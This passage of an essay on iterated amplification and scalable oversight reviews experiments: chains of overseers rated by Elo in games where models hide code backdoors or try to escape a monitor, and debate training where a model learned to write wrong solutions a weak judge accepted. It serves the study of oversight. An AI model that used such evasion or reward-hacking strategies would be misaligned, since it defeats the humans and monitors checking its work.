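One commenter answered that a model could store what it learns in its notes. A capable model might explain a matrix to itself so well that the early layers of its next pass could use the idea immediately, and reinforcement learning could teach it to write such explanations. The commenter also doubted that automating AI research would require inventing anything as deep as linear algebra. Another commenter found Byrnes's argument convincing, and nobody had run the experiment.

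Even if Byrnes is right about frozen networks, each round of iterated amplification trains a new agent on the team's answers, so an idea the team discovers in one round can be in the next agent's weights. Byrnes accepts that an outer loop of retraining might work, and he left it out of his argument. But the team has to discover the idea first, using Hugh and copies of the agent whose weights don't change during the round. This is close to Yudkowsky's question about people who have one day each to get from arithmetic to advanced calculus.

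Byrnes supported his view with reports from mathematicians that language models had not produced useful new concepts. Those reports date from early 2026, and AI has made rapid progress in mathematics since. A commenter on his other post noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had solved an open problem from FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics questions, and took this as a reason to doubt that systems built by amplification must stay below superintelligence. The result is evidence against low estimates of what language models can do, but it is weaker evidence about amplification, which has to get its training signal from people splitting up questions.

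### Tests of amplification itself

In a 2018 paper, Christiano and colleagues ran the whole loop on five artificial problems. In one, the agent received a shuffled list of the numbers from 1 to 64 that mapped each number to another, and had to say where a given number would end up after up to 64 moves. In another, it had to find the distance between two points in a network with 64 points and 128 connections. The other three involved following a chain of assignments to find a variable's value, summing a function's values over all inputs that fit a pattern, and finding the root of a tree.

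A question about 64 moves can be split into two questions about 32, and so on until the answers are on the list. The agent learned all five tasks without being given any correct answers, at worst a little more slowly than a network trained on them. It used about twice as much computation per question. Training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples, while amplification needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question.

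This shows that the loop can be stable, at least on these problems. But a short program split up the problems in place of Hugh. It had a correct method for each one, so the experiment couldn't test whether amplification overcomes a person's limits. Christiano and colleagues wrote that the experiment didn't address whether people can split up interesting real tasks. The agent also learned by imitating the team's answers rather than by earning its approval, although they suspected that many important applications would need training based on approval.

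Ought, a research organization, studied the part that the program had replaced. In its work on "factored cognition", it explored whether people can solve hard problems when each works on an isolated piece. In Saunders's example of what would have to be possible, someone has 15 minutes to solve a problem from a mathematics textbook and can delegate only to people who don't know the subject and also have 15 minutes each. Such experiments involve no training, so they test amplification without distillation. Saunders thought they could also rule out the restricted overseer, because a task that people can't split up while seeing everything won't become easier when they see only a few words.

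### Chains of overseers

More recent experiments mostly concern methods related to amplification. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the broader term "amplified oversight" and includes it in the first of two lines of defense against misaligned AI. Amplified oversight and robust training are supposed to help produce an aligned model. The second line consists of security measures such as monitoring and access control, which are supposed to limit the damage if the model is misaligned anyway. Google DeepMind's approach therefore relies less on the overseer than Christiano's induction does, since an error in one round doesn't have to make the whole approach fail.

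In one form of amplified oversight, two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's work to a human judge. A critic objected that this assumes debaters who care about the truth. A researcher on the project replied that the aim is to design a game that honest players win, whatever they care about. Theorems to this effect hold for idealized games, but he acknowledged that training may not find the strategy they describe.

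Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often a chain of overseers would succeed. As in amplification, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. They had language models play four games against each other and gave each model a separate Elo rating, as in chess, for overseeing and for evading oversight. If the overseer's rating is E_G and its opponent's is E_H, the overseer wins with probability

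p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

The whole chain succeeds only if every step does, so its probability of success is the product of the probabilities for the steps.

Suppose overseeing is so much easier than evading that an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally intelligent opponent. Suppose also that each point of general intelligence adds one point of skill at both roles. If the final AI is 800 points more intelligent than the first overseer, an overseer who supervises it directly is 400 points behind and succeeds about 9% of the time. With four steps of 200 points, each overseer is 200 points ahead and succeeds 76% of the time, so the whole chain succeeds with probability 0.76⁴, or about 33%. Adding a fifth step makes each step easier, but the chain's chance of success begins to fall because one more step has to succeed.

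With the ratings they measured, Engels and colleagues estimated these success rates for an AI that was 400 points more intelligent than the first overseer, using the best number of steps in each game:

| Game | The overseer's task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify the player who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the correct side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer spots malicious behavior hidden in a program | 10.0% |
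| Wargames | A monitor keeps an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

A judge could get half of the debates right by guessing, so debate's large lead over the other games is less impressive than it looks. The researchers had also instructed the models to deceive, so the models were playing a role. The games measured only single steps, and the figures for whole chains assume that failures are independent. Engels and colleagues warn that real steps may depend on each other, which could make errors grow or shrink.

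### Weak judges in debates

In amplification, an independent copy of the agent answers each smaller question, while in debate the answers come from players who are trying to win. Both methods need an overseer who can use help from systems more capable than himself.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so rewards kept rising while accuracy fell. In the debate version, the model also played a critic, which was rewarded for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong, and the judge remained reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and stayed near that level. It peaked at 72.6% without the critic and at 77.3% when the reward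 was based on the correct answers.

In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because the judge favored long arguments. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, though they noted that the limit also stops the critic from explaining subtle errors. They expect that players trained through debate will normally exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. This suggests that Hugh's team would need to watch an assistant who earns approval for finding faults as closely as the agent it criticizes.

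A critic helps only if it knows something that the judge doesn't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles, without training them. In three pairs, adding a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect answers. The judges accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the debate had no effect. With a critic present, those judges also checked the answers less and treated the critic's opinion as testimony. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a tree of copies could face the same danger, since each copy may rely on the others to check the work.

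The best format may depend on how weak the judge is. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to defeat each other. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judges' performance by 6.3% on average but reduced stronger judges' performance by 2.8% and 3.7%.

People seem to gain more from debates than weaker AI models do. Carro and colleagues analyzed 507 judgments by people about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When people instead questioned a single AI adviser who argued for one answer, their accuracy didn't change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%).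 Results with AI judges were mixed. In one comparison, a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. This matters for amplification because Hugh can take part in very few of the sessions in a large tree, so AI copies have to judge the rest.
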